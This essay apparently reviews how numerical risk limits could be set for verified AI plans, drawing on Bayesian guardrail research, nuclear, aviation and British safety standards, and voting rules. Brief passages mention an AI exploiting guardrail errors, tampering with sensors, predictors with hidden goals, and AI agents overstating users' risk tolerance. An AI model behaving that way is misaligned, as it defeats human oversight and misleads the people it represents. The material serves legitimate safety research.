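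Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as observations come in. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability the theory gave to those observations. In the simpler case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough observations, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and this case doesn't cover river data, because wet weeks tend to follow one another and the AI's own releases change the levels it observes.

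For data of this kind there is another bound. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays among those kept at every step, and so:

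P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

The retained theories work much like a credal set that shrinks as data come in. But the guarantee now involves two probabilities, the probability of harm and the probability that the bound fails. If δ is 5%, a bound of "at most 1 in 1,000" comes with a 5% chance that the true risk is at some point higher, and the theorem doesn't limit how much higher.

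The proofs assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the guardrail can compute the posteriors, which in practice it could only approximate. The guardrail also can't distinguish the theories "a home floods" and "the sensor reports a flood", however much evidence it gathers, because both predict the same data while the sensor works. With a small enough α, it will probably keep both theories, and it can then treat tampering with the sensor as a harm to avoid.

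Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, and a hidden rule determines which features pay. If a single payout is too large, the machine explodes and the game ends. This imitates a business whose most profitable actions are its most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 games. They compared their two guardrails with one that averages over the theories and a "cheating" one that is given the hidden rule.

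Even the cheating guardrail, which knows the exact risk of every action, often let the machine explode when it allowed a risk of up to 0.1 per pull. A risk of 0.1 on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion, so knowing the exact risks isn't enough if the limit applies to each pull rather than to all of them together. The results for the guardrail that trims its list of theories depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. In between, it did about as well as plain averaging, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

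The game has 1,024 possible hidden rules, all equally likely at the start. A guarantee with 95% confidence therefore needs α below about 1 in 20,000, and above 1 in 1,024 the theorem guarantees nothing. The guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guaranteed, but with a large α it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose actual chance of causing an explosion was 50%. Only settings without a guarantee were therefore of much use for playing the game. The researchers put overcaution first among the open problems, which also include how to stop an AI from learning to exploit errors in a guardrail that is itself a trained network.

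### Later work on guardrails

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail of this type called Scientist AI. The paper notes that a guardrail often has to estimate what would happen if some premise were true, but the estimate is undefined if the premise has a probability of zero. It suggests that the guardrail should also reject questions whose premise falls below some small probability, especially if harm could result, which means someone must set that threshold too.

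*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more developed version. It uses one threshold for each question put to the system and another for the whole deployment, which avoids the confusion of units in the gambling game. Both thresholds limit the increase in risk compared with giving no answer, measured in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and limiting the increase in log-odds limits how many times larger the odds may become.

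This choice of scale matters because it can allow the largest increases in risk for people who are already in the most danger. Suppose a river authority used the same measure and allowed a plan to double the odds of a flood. In a town that already floods one year in 50, the plan could add almost 2 percentage points of risk. In a town with a one-in-a-million chance of flooding, it could add only about another one in a million.

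Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would push the risk of serious harm above the deployment threshold even with the guardrail in place. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. But the theorem covers hidden goals, not honest mistakes, and it measures harm by what the available data would lead one to expect. If the data contain no sign of sand under the levee, the town could flood even though the predictor worked as intended.

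*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. The proof assumes that "dangerous" describes what programs do, and that some programs are dangerous and others are not. The paper's title goes further than this theorem, since a verifier that requires a proof of safety can block every dangerous plan in its model if it may also reject safe ones.

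### When the model is wrong

All these probabilities depend on a model, or on a list of theories that includes the true one. In *Probing the Improbable*, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined what this means for very small risks. A safety report, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out, doesn't give the probability of a disaster. It gives the probability of a disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

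P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a verifier certifies that a plan floods a home with probability at most 1 in a billion, assuming its river model is right. If the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a flood when it is wrong is 1 in 100, then model error adds a risk of 1 in a million. That makes the true risk about a thousand times the certified figure.

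A better proof would hardly help, because even if the verifier improved its bound to 1 in a trillion, the total risk would still be about 1 in a million. But with a certified bound of 1 in 1,000, the same model error would raise the risk by only a tenth of a percent. Model error therefore matters most for the very small limits that people want for the worst events. Ord and colleagues say that an extra one-in-a-million chance deserves further study if the event is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

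The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues covers only part of this calculation, because using it as a guarantee assumes that any model error leads to a violation. For a year-long plan with a one-in-a-million chance of error each day, it gave an allowance of about 1 in 2,700. If only one such error in 100 floods a home, the added risk is about 1 in 270,000. Adding this to Plan A's certified bound of 1 in 100,000 gives a total risk of up to about 1 in 73,000. Even the most cautious plan would therefore exceed a limit of 1 in 100,000 that took model error into account.

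A 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Their main example comes from physics. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a flaw. The physicists had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but anyone able to check would necessarily find that the Earth had survived. The corrected estimate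 was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year, but the collider had already been running for five years when the flaw was found.

A physicist discussing the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses this figure to argue that when an estimated probability is this low, the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater.

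Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculations. A proof checker is very good at catching errors in the calculations, but it can't detect whether the model has left something out. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and a verifier using their model would have certified the wrong range.

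Errors can make the true risk lower or higher than the stated one, but if the stated risk is 1 in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower and could be far higher. No argument can rule out its own failure, but Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce the problem. If two teams model the river separately, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, both will be wrong only once in 100 million cases. That holds only if their errors are independent, and two teams that rely on the same faulty rain gauge gain much less.

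Another remedy is to make model errors less harmful. Dalrymple's programme included monitors that compare incoming data with the model while a plan runs, and a more cautious backup plan for when verification fails. If the reservoir rises faster than any model allows, the dams could switch to the backup plan before the town floods.

### A complete limit

None of these measures produces a proven figure for model error, so a limit has to include an allowance that somebody has estimated. For water in the living space, a complete version might read:

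> The probability that this plan floods at least one home must be at most 1 in 1,000 under every river model that the review panel has admitted, after adding 1 in 5,000 for errors in the models. A home counts if its living space floods between 1 January and 31 March of the following year and it would have stayed dry in the same weather under the old operating manual.

The verifier would have to prove a bound of 1 in 1,250 to meet this limit, so plan C, at 1 in 1,000, would no longer pass.

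## How have other safety-critical fields chosen their numbers?

Dalrymple and colleagues take nuclear power plants, aircraft and medical devices as models of strict certification, and want AI systems that could do as much damage to meet standards at least as strict. Regulators in these fields have published limits on risk for decades. Anyone who wanted to copy one of those limits for the river would first need to know how the regulators arrived at it and what they were counting.

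### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the probability that a given person dies from a hazard, usually within a year. Societal risk is how often accidents of each size happen, counted over everyone exposed. Two hundred households can each face the same individual risk whether floods strike them one at a time or all together in one rare storm, so a limit on individual risk permits both cases or neither.

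A way to tell them apart goes back to F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, he suggested judging reactors against an acceptable frequency for accidents of each size, with size measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. An F-N curve measures size by deaths instead. It plots a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. On both axes, each step usually multiplies the value by ten.

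Here are four points on the curve of an imaginary dam, with two possible limits:

| Deaths | Accidents at the dam | Gentle limit | Steep limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Once in 500 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| 10 or more | Once in 20,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
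| 1,000 or more | Once in 200,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100 million years |

Each row includes all the rows below it, so the curve never rises from left to right. The dam kills between 10 and 99 people about 3 times in 100,000 years, which is the second frequency minus the third. The dam meets a limit if, at every number of deaths, its accidents are no more frequent than the limit allows. This dam meets the gentle limit but fails the steep one at 100 deaths.

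Under the gentle limit, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times rarer, so small and large accidents can contribute about equally to the average death toll. Under the steep limit, it has to be a hundred times rarer. A steeper line reflects the view that one accident killing 100 people is worse than 100 accidents killing one person each. In 1980, an advisory committee to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a mild version of this view, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, as is usual, 100 deaths in one accident count as about 250.

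The line's height is as much a choice as its slope. Two engineers at the company General Atomics offered alternative limits for reactor accidents with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. One limit allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths, and the other allowed 0.1.

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA planned to adapt these curves to high-stakes AI. In October 2024, it called for proposals on how to find out which curves a society would want.

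### The British limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work in Great Britain. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides those risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, except in exceptional cases such as emergency rescues. Broadly acceptable risks are small enough that HSE would not usually ask for more precautions. Tolerable risks lie between these two, and society is willing to live with them in return for some benefit as long as they are properly controlled.

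HSE sets the upper boundary for an individual's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both groups.

HSE defends the lower figure by comparing it with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. It adds that people accept risks at least as large as the lower figure when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. HSE gives less support for the upper figures, which it took from its earlier work on nuclear power stations. It says they suit the activities that are hardest to control and reflect international agreements. It set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' limit as a matter of judgement.

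These upper limits rarely determine how far companies must reduce risk. Even in farming, forestry and related work, one of the most dangerous sectors, about 1 worker in 13,000 died at work in 1999–2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the pressure for safety comes from another rule, which requires companies to keep tolerable risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

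Suppose a backup gate would cut the chance of a flood that kills 20 people from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in a million. Over 50 years, it would prevent about 0.1 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the gate is worth about £200,000. Under ALARP, the dam's owner could not refuse a £300,000 gate merely because it costs more than it is worth, but could refuse a £20 million one. No British statute defines where between these prices the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

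HSE also limits societal risk. It regards an industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years, which is exactly on the gentle line in the table. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. The limit therefore generalises a political decision about one place. HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different risks, such as flooding from a burst dam, so our river planner has no good reason to use it.

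HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and describes the figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Companies have nevertheless adopted them widely, which Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues lament in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

The framework still applies in 2026, but its use in the nuclear industry is disputed. A government-commissioned review complained that ALARP sometimes forces risks ever lower for negligible benefit, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), kept the framework but promised an expert panel to define its terms for nuclear sites by June, and a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" by the end of the year. The response also objected to guidance that sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation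 dose from a nuclear site, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

By late September, some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days overdue, according to an analysis described in Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). The nuclear regulator, ONR, expected to publish its revised safety principles in December, according to its announcement, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the reforms play down the safety risks and rest more on assumption than evidence.

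### The American nuclear goals

American nuclear regulators began with a number and had trouble deciding what it should apply to. In 1973, federal staff suggested that a serious accident, meaning one that exposed people to more than a certain dose of radiation, should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Three years later, the advisory committee proposed the same frequency for an accident with consequences like those of a medium-sized airliner crash. The new definition left less severe accidents without any such limit, even if they exceeded the radiation dose.

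After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC worked from a principle instead. It decided that nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and then defined "significant". Under the goals the NRC quotes, the average person near a plant should have a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents that is at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the limit is 1 in 2 million per year. A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

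The NRC adopted a trial version of the goals in 1983 and a final version in 1986. The goals are not a regulation, but they have influenced decisions such as whether existing plants need new safety equipment. In 2026, the NRC still presented them as its expectations for acceptably low risk.

Two features of the early versions matter for AI. The NRC's 1982 draft included a separate guideline that large-scale melting of the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The NRC added this guideline because estimates of how a meltdown would affect the public were so uncertain. The 1983 version left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks.

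### One in a billion per flight hour

The aircraft figure that He and colleagues quote has a surprisingly short derivation, which Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* sets out:

1. In the 1970s, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, from all causes.
2. Failures of aircraft systems accounted for about 10% of them, or four per 10 million hours.
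3. New designs should be safer, so the target became less than one such accident per 10 million hours.
4. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target among them gives one in a billion per flight hour for each.

The 100 is a round number, not a count. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, each just meeting its limit, the total would be one accident per million hours, ten times the target.

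The figure per failure also makes flying look safer than the overall target requires. If every such accident killed everyone on board, a passenger who flew 50 hours a year in aircraft that only just met that target would have a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of dying from a system failure. That is five times HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk.

Manufacturers could not confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours by test flights, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and the ways they combine. Regulators do not rely on this calculation alone. European standards for large aircraft, as summarised by Sassofia (2024), keep the one-in-a-billion limit but also require designers to assume that any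 single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) has a similar rule that no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely.

### Matching what people already accept

The aviation target began with an accident rate that passengers already faced. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr had generalized this kind of reasoning by comparing the death rates of various activities with their benefits to infer how much risk society accepts. His best-known conclusion was that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. By this reasoning, a family living by the river should have a much stricter limit than a canoeist.

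In 1981, Starr proposed that the risk from a nuclear plant should not exceed 1 in 10,000 per person per year, which he took to be about the level of risk people routinely accept. An industry group proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 the same year, so even supporters of nuclear power disagreed by a factor of ten.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that people can put up with a risk without approving of it. They may not know about the risk, or may have no affordable way to avoid it. In a 1978 study by Fischhoff's group, people rated the existing risks of many activities and technologies as too high. An example from HSE supports the objection. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable boundary. The deaths still caused public concern, partly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks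 at their tenants' expense.

### Matching the background

The NRC's 0.1% rule measures a hazard by how much it adds to the dangers people already face. This is useful because nobody has to work out what people have consented to. But a background risk is not a standard that anyone chose. HSE's figure for the background risk of death, 1 in 100 a year, is averaged over a lifetime and mostly reflects deaths in old age, so it is a poor comparison for a risk to children.

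A background standard, like a limit on the increase in log-odds, gives the least protection to people already in danger. It also becomes stricter when they make themselves safer. Suppose a plan may raise a home's flood risk by at most 0.1% of its current level. Where homes flood once in 50 years, the limit is 1 in 50,000, and plan A passes because its bound is 1 in 100,000. If the town then built a flood wall that cut flooding to once in 1,000 years, the limit would fall to 1 in a million and the same plan would fail.

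*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Fischhoff and his co-authors, raises the more basic objection that comparing a risk with background risk leaves out the benefits of taking the risk and the cost of avoiding it.

### Weighing costs against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis includes both, but it requires putting a price on safety. The industry group that proposed 1 in 100,000 suggested spending up to $100 to avoid each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed, and equated this with $1 million per life saved. The NRC adopted ten times that amount, $1,000 per person-rem, for its trial period. Its advisory committee had suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent an early death. Each price contains a judgement about whose deaths matter most, and Fischhoff and his co-authors warned that such judgements are easy to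 miss in a technical analysis.

HSE's main objection is that this method sets no upper bound on risk. Huemer's finite weight for violations has the same problem. HSE therefore sets a fixed limit for the worst risks and weighs costs against benefits below it, with established good practice as the minimum at every level. This combination seems better than any one method, because the fixed limit prevents benefits to others from justifying extreme risks to anyone, and the ALARP rule stops companies from treating the limit as a target. But this doesn't justify setting the limit at 1 in 10,000 in particular.

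Fischhoff and his co-authors argued that people choose between options that each carry some risk, rather than accepting risks in themselves. HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants fits this view. It advises against building homes where the risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, although its general limit for the public is ten times higher. The housing limit is stricter because refusing planning permission is cheap compared with making an existing plant safer for people who already live beside it.

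### What carries over to AI plans

The figures themselves do not transfer well to AI plans. Most of them concern deaths, and HSE has proposed numerical criteria for very few other harms. The NRC's advisers considered a limit on the loss of farmland or an important aquifer but could not find a sound basis for one. A flooded living room is a boundary violation even if everyone gets out in time, but HSE's 1 in 10,000 and the NRC's 0.1% were not meant to cover it.

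Aviation had millions of flight hours to start from, but nobody has a record of thousands of AI-run rivers. Testing is a weak substitute for such a record. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time, and it would take about 3 million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. They also note that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them, which would make the earlier miles a poor guide to later failures.

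Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so each flight adds to the evidence about the next one. A developer may replace an AI system within months, and the river gets a new plan every year. The people exposed to the risk are also harder to identify. The NRC could count the people living within a mile of a plant, but a plan that acts through markets or computer networks has no such perimeter. People may also attack an AI system deliberately, and the NRC left out the risk of sabotage.

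These fields' methods are more useful than their numbers. Like the NRC's guideline on core melts, a specification for the river could limit how often the reservoir rises above a warning level. That happens more often than a flood, so engineers could check the predicted frequency against experience within a few years. The specification could also adapt the aviation rule on single failures and require that no single stuck gate or faulty gauge can flood a home, however reliable its maker says it is. This would give some protection even if the probabilities in the world model were wrong.

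Under ALARP, differences in risk below the limit would also matter, though they don't affect the verifier's test. Whoever proposes plan B would have to show that making it safer would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. But the verifier reports a certified bound, not the true risk. A better proof would lower the bound without making the homes any safer, and it may be cheaper than a better gate.

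## Who should set the number for AI plans?

In other industries, public regulators have mostly decided how much risk is too much. The designs for verified AI plans list several parties who could decide this but don't specify which one should. Who decides matters because a proof can't establish how much risk is acceptable.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A verifier's premises describe rain, gates, ground and houses, so its conclusions can only describe those things. It might prove that plan C floods a home with probability at most 1 in 1,000. To prove that plan C is acceptable, it would need another premise, such as "a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 is acceptable", and that premise is the limit. A more capable AI could find tighter bounds or better models, but neither would supply the missing premise.

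This suggests a division of labour in which scientists estimate risks and somebody with public authority decides which ones to accept. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt this division in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, Rudner wrote that we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

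Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people act on them, as a verifier appears to do. But Rudner had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. The levee example supports his point. If the modellers leave out the layer of sand because they find it too unlikely, the high-water plan passes, even though the town faces a flood risk of 1 in 200 if the sand is there. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also set the standard for leaving models out, because otherwise the modellers can loosen the limit in practice without changing the number.

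Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that no mathematical formalism can settle what "safe" means. They compare the word to "heap". If you take grains of sand from a heap one at a time, at which grain does it stop being a heap? They distinguish three answers, each of which leads to a different way of designing AI:

- A sharp line exists, and we just don't know where. Designers who think this way try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour.
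- No single description could capture everything people value. People must therefore be able to refuse a system altogether.
- The line is wherever a community's use of the word puts it, so different communities can draw it differently. Designers then tend to check whether outcomes are fair across groups.

On the first view, the right limit for the river is a fact that a good enough survey could discover. Dobbe and colleagues object that people's behaviour sometimes provides too little data to learn from. That is true here, since hardly anyone has to choose between flood risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. They think each view is incomplete, and that developers need to hear from the people affected throughout a system's life. They give special weight to dissent, which they treat as a sign that the specification needs to change.

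Their argument still allows an exact limit as a public rule, like a speed limit, but it means that people choose the limit and should have to answer for their choice. Deliberation may not produce agreement either, so someone still needs the authority to end the discussion.

### Developers and regulators

The developer knows its system best and can revise a limit as quickly as it revises the system. But it profits when plans run, while other people's homes are the ones at risk of flooding. In his 2024 call for proposals at ARIA, Dalrymple acknowledged that organisations building these systems could impose large risks on everyone else. He asked for rules they could write into their bylaws that would make them take those risks seriously when deciding whether to release a system or run a dangerous experiment. The first organisation meant to adopt such rules was a non-profit to which ARIA planned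 to give £18 million on condition of strong governance, but ARIA later cancelled the award.

Good technology doesn't remove the problem. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems and the institutions around them to be aligned together. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) summarises the idea by saying that a system can do what its operator intended and still cause harm if the operator's aims conflict with the public's. If a water company had set the limit at 1 in 10, for example, even a flawless verifier would do little to reassure the town.

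A regulator doesn't share the developer's profits and can hold competing developers to the same limit. It can also combine a fixed limit with case-by-case judgement, as HSE does. However, it depends on developers for much of its information, and its authority ends at the border even if the river continues into another country.

A limit with the force of law might also bind the AI directly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Such an AI would reject plan D under a legal limit of 1 in 1,000, whatever the farmers told it to do. But laws on dangerous activities often require "reasonable" care, which an AI can't compare with a certified bound. Somebody would first have to turn the legal standard into a number, and that person would in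 effect set the limit.

### The founding coalition

The Open Agency Architecture describes something closer to an international project, in which companies and states build the system together and bargain over what it does. Dalrymple argued that this would make cooperation more attractive, since decision-makers have more reason to join a coalition and stop racing one another if they can see how it will govern the system and expect to do better by joining.

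Kolly and Segerie objected that the plan relies on a political bargain where others would use a technical solution. They asked who would count, with what weight, and how anyone would measure what each party gains and loses in each possible future. In a reply printed in the same post, Dalrymple concedes much of this. He says the approach also requires "saying something substantive" about who gets strong bargaining power, and suggests citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. This answers part of the question of who would count, but he doesn't say how to weight them. The founders would also still be in charge at the start, because somebody has to decide which assemblies to admit before any assembly can vote.

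Another problem with the weighted majority vote in the 2022 sketch is that people vote on a particular plan. Suppose the farmers hold 60% of the votes. They gain most from plan D, so in a simple vote among the four plans they could choose it over the town's objections. A limit protects the town only if the coalition sets it before the vote and the farmers cannot raise it afterwards by the same majority. Setting the limit before the search for plans begins would be better still, because nobody would yet know which plan a looser limit would allow.

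### The people exposed

If others should not cross a boundary uninvited, the people inside it are the obvious ones to ask how much risk to allow. They know things about the harm that a risk analyst may miss, such as which neighbour can't climb the stairs. They also have no reason to dismiss a small probability of losing their own homes.

Taken literally, though, this gives every household a veto. With 200 homes along the river, one refusal would stop a plan that the other 199 want, and a household that doesn't mind the risk could still refuse until it was paid. Consent can also be too easy to get. A family that can't afford to move might agree to a risk of 1 in 100 for a small payment, although nobody would think the risk fair. And the developer often can't tell whom to ask until the plan exists.

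Majority voting among the people exposed avoids the single veto but lets a majority impose risk on a minority. If a plan puts all of its risk on the 20 lowest homes, the other 180 households can outvote those 20 every time.

### A representative assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen to be representative of the population, often by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its members don't have to win elections, and most have no stake in the developer. According to *Habermolt* (2026), people often see these assemblies' recommendations as more legitimate than those of legislatures.

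A forum post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it is prepared to bear, because these judgments take reflection and can be made slowly. Experts would diagnose technical failures, since that work must be done quickly and may involve dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within bounds that an assembly had set in advance, and an assembly would later review whether they had acted properly. For the river, the assembly would set the limit, engineers would build the models, and a dam operator facing a sudden storm would already know what risks to take.

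The post's main precedent is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which already had a long-term emissions target and drew up policy proposals for meeting it fairly. The river's assembly would have to choose the number a verifier needs. Most people have little feeling for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the assembly's answer could depend heavily on how the organisers present the figures. It might help to show members the risk for the whole river over a lifetime. For example, a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year means about an 8% chance of at least one flooded home in 80 years.

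Deliberative groups are also limited by their size, and have traditionally included only tens or hundreds of people (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *Habermolt* describes a public platform that tries to include more people by using AI representatives. An AI agent interviews each user about their views and takes part in discussions while the user is away, and the user can inspect and correct the results. This poses a problem when the platform is used to set a limit on AI risk. If the agents tend to overstate how much risk their users would accept, AI will have helped loosen a rule meant to constrain it, while each user sees only a small discrepancy.

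In a 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann writes that specifications should reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". A poll can't show that a specification meets this standard, because it records what people think before they have reflected. An assembly comes closer, but only its members have reflected, and the rest of the town may not accept what their neighbours concluded over several weekends.

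### ARIA's six teams

The 2024 call offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on these questions, including how people could deliberate about acceptable risk, how to bargain when they disagree, and how to find the F-N curves that a society would want. ARIA funded six teams, none of which has F-N curves in its project title. They work on law-following AI, better formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, privacy-preserving verification, the aggregation of safety preferences, and deliberative specifications.

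Two of the teams deal with deliberation or voting directly. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads the work on deliberative specifications. Before the grant, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratic control is especially valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. They cited as first steps Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which both asked the public how AI should behave. On its *Adoption* page, the foundation describes its task for ARIA as designing deliberative processes for writing formal safety specifications and coordinating their use, but it reports no results.

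The other team, led by Markus Brill, has worked out a voting method for deciding which options a group consents to (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*). Each voter scores every option and says which ones are acceptable. The method returns a set of permitted options, which may be empty or include everything, and somebody chooses among them later. This fits the river case well, where a limit first rules out some plans and bargaining then picks one of the rest.

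They give three reasons for withholding consent from an option: too few people accept it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Their preferred rule for the first two, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, lets a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable if:

(size of the group) ÷ (number of voters who accept the option) > 1 − (share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it)

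A group therefore needs fewer members to block an option that they rank near the bottom, or one that few others accept.

Suppose 100 residents vote on four possible limits: 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The 21 residents of the lowest homes prefer the three stricter limits and find 1 in 100 unacceptable. The other 79 accept it, so a majority vote would easily approve it. The left side of the new rule is 21 ÷ 79, or about 0.27. The right side is 0.25 because the 21 residents prefer three of the four options. The left side is larger, so they can block the limit. A group of 20 would just fail. To block 1 in 1,000 as well, they would need 34 people who found it unacceptable. Dong and colleagues prove that no option can pass without the approval of at least half the voters, so the rule protects majorities too.

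The example also shows that whoever writes the list of options can take away a minority's veto by adding a limit that has no chance of winning. Suppose the organisers add a fifth option, 1 in 10, which nobody wants. The low-lying residents now prefer only three options out of five to the 1 in 100 limit, so the right side rises to 0.4, and they need 29 people to block it instead of 21. To prevent this when setting a limit on risk, an independent body would have to fix the list, or the voters would have to choose from a continuous range with ends that were already settled.

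For the third reason, the researchers add a step: if there is at least one option that everybody accepts, the method rejects every option that anybody finds unacceptable. For example, if all 100 residents could live with 1 in 100,000, a single objector could rule out all the looser limits. A farmer who knew this would have a motive to call the strictest limit unacceptable even if he could live with it. The paper assumes that voters are honest and leaves incentives for later work.

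The team tested its rules on five data sets, including surveys from political elections, people's judgements of AI answers to ethical questions, and priorities for kidney transplants. In 37 of 60 kidney cases, plain majority approval let through an option that a minority should have been able to veto. In all 60, a rule that protected only minorities let through options that fewer than half the voters accepted, and in the median case the least popular of these had 8% approval. The combined rule avoided both problems in every data set. None of the five data sets records how probable a harm people would tolerate, so the results support the voting rule but don't show what limit people would choose.

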